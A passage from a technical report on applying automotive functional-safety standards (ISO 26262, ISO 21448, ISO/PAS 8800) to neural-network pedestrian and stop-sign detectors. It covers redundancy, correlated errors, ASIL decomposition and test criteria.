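| Range checks | Yes | Rejects a box outside the image |
| Plausibility checks | Only for stated properties | Rejects a "pedestrian" four metres tall |
| Detection of data errors | Yes, for corrupted data | A checksum reveals an altered weight |
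| External monitoring | Only for stated properties, apart from timing | A separate processor checks the detector's output |
| Control flow monitoring | Yes | Reveals a skipped layer |
| Diverse design | As far as the designs make different errors | Two detectors with different training data |
| Static recovery | Yes, for the inference code | Recomputes a frame after a memory error |
| Graceful degradation | Yes, once something has detected the problem | Slows the car in fog |
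| Parallel redundancy | As far as the channels make different errors | A radar channel beside the camera |
| Correcting codes | Yes | Repairs a flipped bit in a weight |

Salay and Czarnecki limit the detection of data errors to the scope of a partial specification. This limit is too strict for error-detecting codes and duplicate storage, the examples in the 2018 edition, because a checksum can detect corrupted data without any definition of a pedestrian.

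Most of the error detection mechanisms that work unchanged on neural networks don't catch missed pedestrians. The network runs the same layers in the same order whether or not it finds the person, so checking the order of execution doesn't reveal the miss. Recomputing a frame can correct a passing memory error, but it repeats a learned mistake. The notes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 similarly distinguish between running similar software twice, which mainly controls hardware faults, and running dissimilar software in parallel, which addresses systematic faults.

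Graceful degradation can help with learned errors. The car in the earlier example needs 9.25 metres to stop from 36 km/h. If fog cuts the detector's range from 10 metres to 5, the car must detect the change before it can respond by slowing to 24 km/h, from which it can stop in about 4.8 metres.

### Three arrangements around a pedestrian detector

Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to combine these mechanisms. In a safety envelope, a programmed component enforces a stricter requirement that engineers can specify completely, such as avoiding every obstacle:

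1. A program uses laser or radar measurements to find anything in the car's path, without classifying it.
2. The network looks for pedestrians, and the planner uses its output to drive well, for instance by slowing early for someone at the kerb.
3. The program compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the stopping distance.
4. If the car is about to run out of room, the program overrides the planner and brakes.

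At 36 km/h, the program has to act before the obstacle is 9.25 metres away. ISO/IEC warns that simple output limits do not suit systems that respond slowly, and that engineers need to calculate in which states the back-up can still keep the system safe. If the limits are too tight, however, the network merely imitates the limiter. Salay and Czarnecki say the envelope guarantees a zero error rate, but this is too optimistic because the program's sensor can also miss an obstacle.

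A conservative fallback, which they adapt from the Simplex architecture for control systems, takes over only when the network is unsure. Suppose a laser sensor has found an object 1.7 metres tall, and the team has set a confidence threshold of 0.9:

1. The network classifies the object as a litter bin with a confidence of 0.6.
2. Because this is below 0.9, a program applies the rule that anything under 2.44 metres is a pedestrian.
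3. The planner treats the object as a pedestrian and allows for unpredictable movement.

If the network had been wrong with a confidence of 0.97, the fallback would not have started. ISO/IEC warns that classifiers often produce incorrect outputs with high confidence. The arrangement also needs another sensor to find the object, because a camera detector that misses a person provides no confidence value to check.

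The remaining arrangement is a runtime check of the partial specification:

1. A monitor checks the precondition, for example that the image is bright enough. If it is not, the car should not trust the output.
2. The monitor checks the output, for example that each reported pedestrian is under 2.44 metres tall and that a tracked person does not suddenly vanish.
3. If a check fails, the monitor disables the function and brings the car to a safe state.

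These checks can catch a person who disappears between frames, but not someone the network never detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A check for vanished objects has at most those 14 frames to react.

Some researchers therefore train a monitor to recognise frames with missed objects. *LFA* (2026) labels a training frame as an error if any real object has no matching box, and the monitor learns to predict this label from the detector's internal layers. The monitor is not limited to checking stated properties, but it is itself a learned component and depends on values that the faulty detector computed.

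### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Part 9 of the standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which a team replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal alone. The team may then develop each at a lower ASIL. *ASIL Decomposition*, an anonymous online reference, lists B plus B and C plus A as common splits of ASIL D. Part 9 also allows D plus ordinary quality management (QM). Brackets after the new level show the original, as in B(D).

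Suppose that braking for pedestrians within 10 metres is an ASIL D requirement:

| Element | Its requirement | Equal split | Unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Request braking for any pedestrian | B(D) | QM(D) |
| Programmed radar or laser channel | Request braking for any obstacle | B(D) | D(D) |
| Brake controller | Brake if either channel requests it | D | D |

The controller stays at ASIL D because a fault in it would defeat both channels. The equal split still requires ASIL B evidence for the network, which the team may be unable to provide. The unequal split avoids this requirement, but the whole safety argument then depends on the conventional channel, as in the safety envelope.

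Each split can help prevent missed braking or needless braking, but not both. If the car brakes whenever either channel signals it to, and each channel does so needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the car may brake needlessly twice in that time. To prevent needless braking, the controller could require both channels to agree, but then a pedestrian would be in danger if either channel missed them.

The two channels must also be sufficiently independent. Otherwise both requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Besides ensuring that one channel cannot corrupt the other's memory, the team has to look for single causes that defeat both, such as a shared power supply. Fog is a harder case because it can blind both channels even when they are working as designed. The same paper proposes extending the analysis of dependent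 failures to cover such limitations.

### How often two detectors miss the same person

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If one detector misses 30% of the pedestrians the other misses, both miss 30 in 10,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, give a formula for two detectors with the same small error probability p:

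P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The joint rate of 0.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint rate from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Two detectors with no parts in common can still miss the same people, because some people are harder to detect than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), all the detectors compared missed people more often when their legs were aligned, a common posture for someone waiting to cross. Suppose one pedestrian in 30 is hard to detect, and each detector independently misses 30% of these people and nobody else. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, about 333 are hard to detect, each detector misses about 100, and both miss about 30 of the same people.

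*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found the same problem in ordinary software. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

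If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision.

The programs were short and all solved the same problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may achieve less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton also found dependent failures, and Hatton later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability.

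### Shared errors among vision networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs when they had the same training data and architecture. It was still 0.58 and 0.65 when they had separate data, different architectures and different starting weights. The correlation was at least 0.99 on the eighth of the images where the two networks were most certain, so a second network would hardly ever have caught a confident mistake. Training the networks to make different errors could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse.

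Almost all of the improvement came from separating the training data, but the architectures differed by only one layer, and larger differences seem to help more. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested detectors in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections. YOLOv8n was wrong in 19.4% of cases. It shared errors with the closely related YOLOv5n in 15.6% of cases, but with FCOS, which has a different design, in only 7.8%.

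Five different detectors were all wrong in 4.4% of cases. If each had an error rate of 19.4% and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. The 4.4% somewhat understates how often the detectors fail together, because the researchers divide the shared errors by a total that grows with each added detector's false detections.

Tests outside driving give similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten models that classify pixels in hyperspectral images. Of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. ISO/IEC's statement that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases therefore looks wrong for vision networks.

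Proving that two networks are independent enough to meet a very low target would also take too much data. Suppose the permitted probability of a joint error is 10⁻⁸ per image. Testing the pair directly takes about 300 million images without a joint error. If the networks were independent, testing each on about 37,000 images would be enough. But by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about 270 million images, almost as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between programs at such low failure rates.

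For a more modest target, the team can test the two detectors together and count the people both miss. In the example with 1% miss rates, 10,000 encounters would easily be enough to tell 30 joint misses from one.

Using different sensors should reduce shared errors further. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar (laser) detector on the same recorded traffic. Their results for the nuScenes data set give these miss rates:

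| Objects | Camera | Lidar | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed, close to the 30% in the example above. The correlation was about 0.16, well below the correlations between the small image classifiers. In the pedestrian row, distance probably explains part of the overlap, since both detectors get worse with distance.

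The high individual miss rates overstate the danger for emergency braking. A predicted box counted as a match only if its overlap with the true box, seen from above, exceeded 30% of their combined area. A sideways error of 0.4 metres for a person 0.7 metres wide and deep would therefore count as a miss, though the car would still brake.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) helps explain the partial overlap. The performance of camera detectors depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and that of lidar detectors more on the pedestrian's speed. Both did better when more of the person was visible, so a parked van can hide someone from both sensors.

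The team must keep the channels separate to benefit from the difference, because a single network with two sensors does not provide two redundant channels. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested two networks that combine camera and lidar data. Without lidar data, the networks lost 89% and 95% of their detection scores, although the cameras still worked.

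### Whether a simple checker can know better

All these arrangements assume that something in the car can detect when the network is wrong. When the safety function is perception, a simple checker may have no reliable reference to compare the network's output against. To overrule the network correctly, it may need to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag. A conventional program that could do this reliably would make the network unnecessary, and if the checker is another network, the team has a second component it cannot fully verify.

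A collision checker doesn't need to know what an object is. A laser pulse that returns after 67 nanoseconds has reflected off something 10 metres away, and engineers can completely specify the calculation that gives this distance. Radar can also measure how fast the gap is closing. These measurements can be wrong, but the errors don't come from gaps in training data, such as missing images of wheelchair users. This advantage applies only if conventional code processes the measurements, and the lidar detector in Cao and colleagues' study was a trained network.

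*Certified Control* makes the checker's task easier still. The main controller, which may use neural networks, must supply evidence that its planned action is safe, and a small monitor only checks this evidence. To continue at 36 km/h, for example, the controller might submit laser measurements of the lane ahead. The monitor would check that they leave no gap wide enough to hide a person and that nothing is within the stopping distance. The researchers have tested the approach in simulation and on a small racecar, but these tests give little indication of how often a full-sized car would brake needlessly in traffic.

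Physical measurements also show where a person is but not what they are about to do. If someone steps into the lane 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, the car covers 3 metres before it starts braking and hits the person at about 30 km/h. A network that had recognised a pedestrian at the kerb could have slowed the car earlier, so the obstacle checker cannot fully replace it.

For some tasks, distance measurements do not help. A laser sensor measures the same distance to a traffic light whether the light is red or green. A map can show that there should be a light at a junction, and a program can stop the car if the network reports none. But if the network reports green when the light is red, the car would need a second judgement of the colour to detect the error. If that judgement comes from a second camera network, the team has to measure how often both networks mistake the same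 red light for green.

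## How do current standards divide the work between Part 6 and AI-specific rules?

ISO 26262 applies if a camera network misses a stop sign because a memory error has altered one of its weights, while ISO 21448 applies if the network never learned to recognise stop signs in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and requires an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI in a particular vehicle, which draws on evidence about both kinds of failure.

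ISO chose this approach because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes fast. In ISO's view, no set of detailed requirements could make the risk acceptably low in every project. Teams therefore have more freedom than under Part 6's method tables, but they have to justify more of their choices.

### One stop-sign detector, several sets of rules

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies much of this process to a stop-sign detector. The detector cleans up each camera image, draws boxes around objects and labels them. Other software combines the results with data from other sources and decides how the car should react.

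The rules for such a project divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the project | Example of a problem | Where the main rules are |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The team permits too many missed signs | ISO 26262 Part 3 and ISO 21448 |
| Inference code and image clean-up | A loop writes past the end of an array | ISO 26262 Part 6 |
| Processor and memory | A bit flips in a weight | ISO 26262 Part 5 |
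| Data | Too few images show heavy rain | ISO/PAS 8800, on data |
| Parameters | The network misses signs in fog | ISO/PAS 8800, extending ISO 21448 |
| Training software and tools | A converter changes the network's answers | ISO/PAS 8800, on confidence in tools |
| Cars in use | A country redesigns its signs | ISO/PAS 8800, on operation |

Hawkins covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes the team deals with hardware failures and software faults elsewhere. The team therefore still has to do all of the Part 6 work on the inference code.

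The division is least clear for mistakes in the training software. Suppose a script swaps the labels for "stop" and "give way" in some of the training images. The script has an ordinary bug but never runs in the car, and the resulting network misreads signs even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model for tracing functional insufficiencies to their sources. This helps the team find the bug in the script, which collecting more images would not fix.

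ISO/PAS 8800 also has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies to functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this unit, but ISO 21448 does not.

Part 6's four methods for deriving test cases, discussed earlier (2018, Table 8), carry over to the network itself. ISO/PAS 8800 requires testers to use a suitable combination of them, and each test case needs a pass criterion. If a test case can be a set of images, the criterion can be a minimum score, so the network can pass despite a few errors.

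### From missed signs to a test score

The requirements for the detector start with an analysis, in line with ISO 26262, of how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Hawkins does not give a number, but arrives at three safety requirements for the network:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none. The wording of the permitted error is ambiguous, but it probably means fewer than 1% of frames.
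- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% figure counts frames, so it only loosely limits the number of missed signs. At one stop sign per mile, a network that never detects 5% of the signs can meet the requirement and miss 50 signs in 1,000 miles. Hawkins expects the decision software to combine several frames, but this helps only if the missed frames are spread across different signs.

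The average also does not show when the misses happen. A car travelling at 20 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 73 metres to stop. If a sign comes within range at 80 metres, the network has only three or four frames to recognise it at ten frames a second. A network could miss every sign in the first two of that sign's 40 frames and still reach 95%.

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one that developers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the network reports). A network that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms scores 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 and passes, even though the first safety requirement is 95%.

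The score measures position by how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, so the team also has to relate this overlap to the 1.2-metre distance limit. The team needs to know that any box that breaks the limit also fails the score. Hawkins proposes showing the converse, that a box bad enough to fail the score also breaks the limit, which does not establish this.

That may not be true. A predicted box that is 5% too narrow and 5% too short can still cover 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the true box, an excellent match. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 84 metres, an error more than three times the limit.

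A team could fix these problems by setting separate limits for missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The problems are also fairly easy to find, because the use case sets out each step from the vehicle to the test score. ISO/PAS 8800 requires this kind of traceability, which here lets a reviewer check the steps even though nobody can interpret the network's parameters.

### German images for British roads

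The network must also reach the same score across a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must include every viable combination.

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, and covering every combination for each kind would take 74,304. Some combinations cannot occur, but the team would still have few or no images for many of the others.

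The example team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic images. It used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then checked a random sample of the generated images. This check can show whether the images look right to a person, but not whether the network reacts to them as it would to real weather. Ghalan and colleagues found that a steering network reacted very differently to two kinds of artificial fog.

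The car is meant for the United Kingdom, but the images come from Germany. The team removed signs that British roads do not have. Removing them doesn't add the British signs that Germany lacks, although another data requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. The team also confirmed that the German camera was comparable to the car's. But Germans drive on the right, so many of the signs will be on the other side of the picture.

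Hawkins's example is simplified, and a real team would presumably collect British images. It still shows how a data requirement can appear to be met when the team has checked only part of it.

### Building and testing the detector

The developers start with a YOLO object detector and reuse weights from a network built for an autonomous truck. They train many versions, discard those that fail the requirements on internal test data and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They record the reasons for each choice in a development log.

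Choosing the best of many versions tends to overstate how good that version is, because it may have done well on those test images by chance. A separate group therefore creates the data for the final verification, adding extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The chosen network scores at least 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. Whether this is enough depends on how haze strength relates to the four fog levels in the requirement. Hawkins also wants the network to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but gives no measurements of human drivers for comparison.

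If the network fails in thick fog, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the system. Those engineers might restrict the car to lighter fog, or have the image clean-up step reject foggy images and bring the car to a safe state. A programmer is normally expected to fix a unit that fails its requirements, but a network's developers may have no fix, so reporting the problem to those engineers is often sensible.

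### Three technology classes

The technical report on functional safety and AI discussed earlier, ISO/IEC TR 5469, offers another way to decide how far existing rules apply. ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes, with these consequences for the method tables:

| Class | Definition | Consequence for the tables |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards | Use the tables as they are |
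| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently | Use the rows that apply and add other methods |
| III | No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently | No selection of rows is enough |

The parts of one network can belong to different classes. ISO/IEC puts the C++ libraries that run a network in Class I and says that deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III. The row-by-row annex discussed earlier covers only Class I.

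The classes are less helpful for a pedestrian detector than they look, because a team can place the detector in Class II only if it has already found additional methods that work well enough. The classification does not help the team determine whether its methods meet that condition. Classifying the detector is still useful because it requires the team to state openly when it has no sufficient methods.

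ISO/IEC combines the classes with usage levels, which describe what the AI does:

- At level A, it is part of a safety-related system, either making decisions (A1) or supporting them, for instance with diagnostics (A2).
- At level B, engineers use it only during development.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often an emergency brake has to act.
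- At level D, it is separated so well that it cannot affect safety.

For Class III technology, ISO/IEC knows of no sufficient methods at levels A to C. On this reading, adding a programmed safety envelope that checks for obstacles does not make a Class III network acceptable for driving the car, because the network affects how often the envelope must act and so would be at least at level C. The scheme also limits AI at levels A to C to learning during development, which rules out networks that keep learning on the road.

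ISO/PAS 8800 covers levels A and C, but ISO says the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Such tools include the generative model that added rain to the stop-sign images and a coding agent that writes inference code. Teams that use them can apply Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers confidence in software tools. However, a model that generates training images is hard to assess the way a team would assess a compiler, because nobody can specify the correct image.

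### Proposals to replace the missing methods

Researchers had suggested replacements for the inapplicable methods well before ISO/PAS 8800. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to state the purpose of each technique so that a team could achieve that purpose by other means. ISO/PAS 8800 takes much the same approach. For example, a team may choose its AI technology but must justify that the technology can meet the safety requirements. However, stating a purpose does not determine how much evidence is enough. Two assessors could agree that the test data must be representative but disagree about whether 52,000 German images are representative.

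Salay and Czarnecki's added requirements are more specific, and the stop-sign detector would not meet all of them:

| Salay and Czarnecki's proposal | What happens in the use case |
|---|---|
| Collect more data for high-risk situations | Equal numbers of each sign, with extra difficult cases for verification |
| Use the most interpretable model that can do the job, or justify another | YOLO, because it has worked in automated driving |
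| Explain why tests pass or fail | A measurement of how much haze the network tolerates |

The use case's rule that each class should have the same number of images is doubtful for safety. It led the team to discard speed-limit images and merge several wildlife warnings into one class. Missing a stop sign is probably more dangerous than missing a deer warning, which is a good reason to collect more images of stop signs. Hawkins does recognise that verification data should not be balanced this way.

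Salay and Czarnecki derived their proposals by analysing the standard and did not test whether the proposals make a network safer. Indirect evidence from other studies is mixed. Retraining on difficult images improved Pavlitskaya and colleagues' person detector, but some of Cheng and colleagues' motorway networks produced unsafe suggestions even though their training data had been checked. The evidence in favour of explaining test results is weaker, because Gagvani and colleagues' features predicted braking poorly.

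Other proposals reorganise the work. Radlak and colleagues start at the vehicle level. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke propose adding machine learning phases to the ISO 26262 life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 now has its own life cycle, in which teams repeat the steps as they find problems.

A life cycle can prevent some omissions. If verification requires a separate data set, someone has to create one before the developers have used all the images. But a life cycle does little to ensure that the data are good, and the German images passed through every phase of the use case. Hawkins presents a single pass through the process but expects a real project to repeat it, perhaps with better requirements each time.

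Researchers could test these proposals without waiting for accidents. They could give the same task to 20 teams, have half follow a proposed process, and compare the finished networks on road images no team had seen. Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers shows that such a study is feasible. The stop-sign use case shows that a team can follow ISO/PAS 8800, but without a comparison group it provides no evidence that doing so reduces risk.

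### The third edition of ISO 26262

Work on a new version of Part 6 began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO marked the current edition, ISO (2018), for revision in July 2025, and the new version had reached a second working draft by August 2026.

Several other parts have since moved ahead. ISO opened ballots on the drafts of Parts 5, 8 and 10 on 14 October 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*; *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*; *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*). The Part 8 ballot lasts 12 weeks, so voting should end in early January 2027. In Britain, BSI is taking comments on Parts 3 and 12 until 7 December 2026. Part 6 may well be on the same schedule, but its last known stage is the working draft.

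The most direct prediction about the third edition's contents is in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, a January 2024 blog post by UL, a company that tests and certifies products. It predicts a Part 6 tailored to machine learning, with a longer Annex C and publication in 2027. That date still looks possible, but the prediction about the contents is weaker evidence because UL published it nine months before the Part 6 project officially began.

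Extending Annex C, which covers calibration data, would still make sense. New rules would not make up for the missing specification, but they could require a team to record which data and training program produced a set of parameters, and to show that the car has loaded the right set.

Related documents are changing too. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. ISO published it in 2025, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO and IEC planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 as a successor to TR 5469, with requirements as well as guidance. The software part of the parent standard, IEC 61508-3, is also under revision. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) finished its consultation stage in May 2025, with publication planned for September 2026. Changes to IEC 61508-3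 would not automatically change Part 6, which ISO maintains separately.

The new edition's draft of Part 8 exempts systems already in production or under development when the edition comes out, so the 2018 method tables will remain in use for years.

The drafts of Parts 8 and 10 also exclude nominal performance, in the same words as the 2018 edition. If Part 6 keeps this exclusion, a working network's failure to detect a stop sign in fog will still fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.
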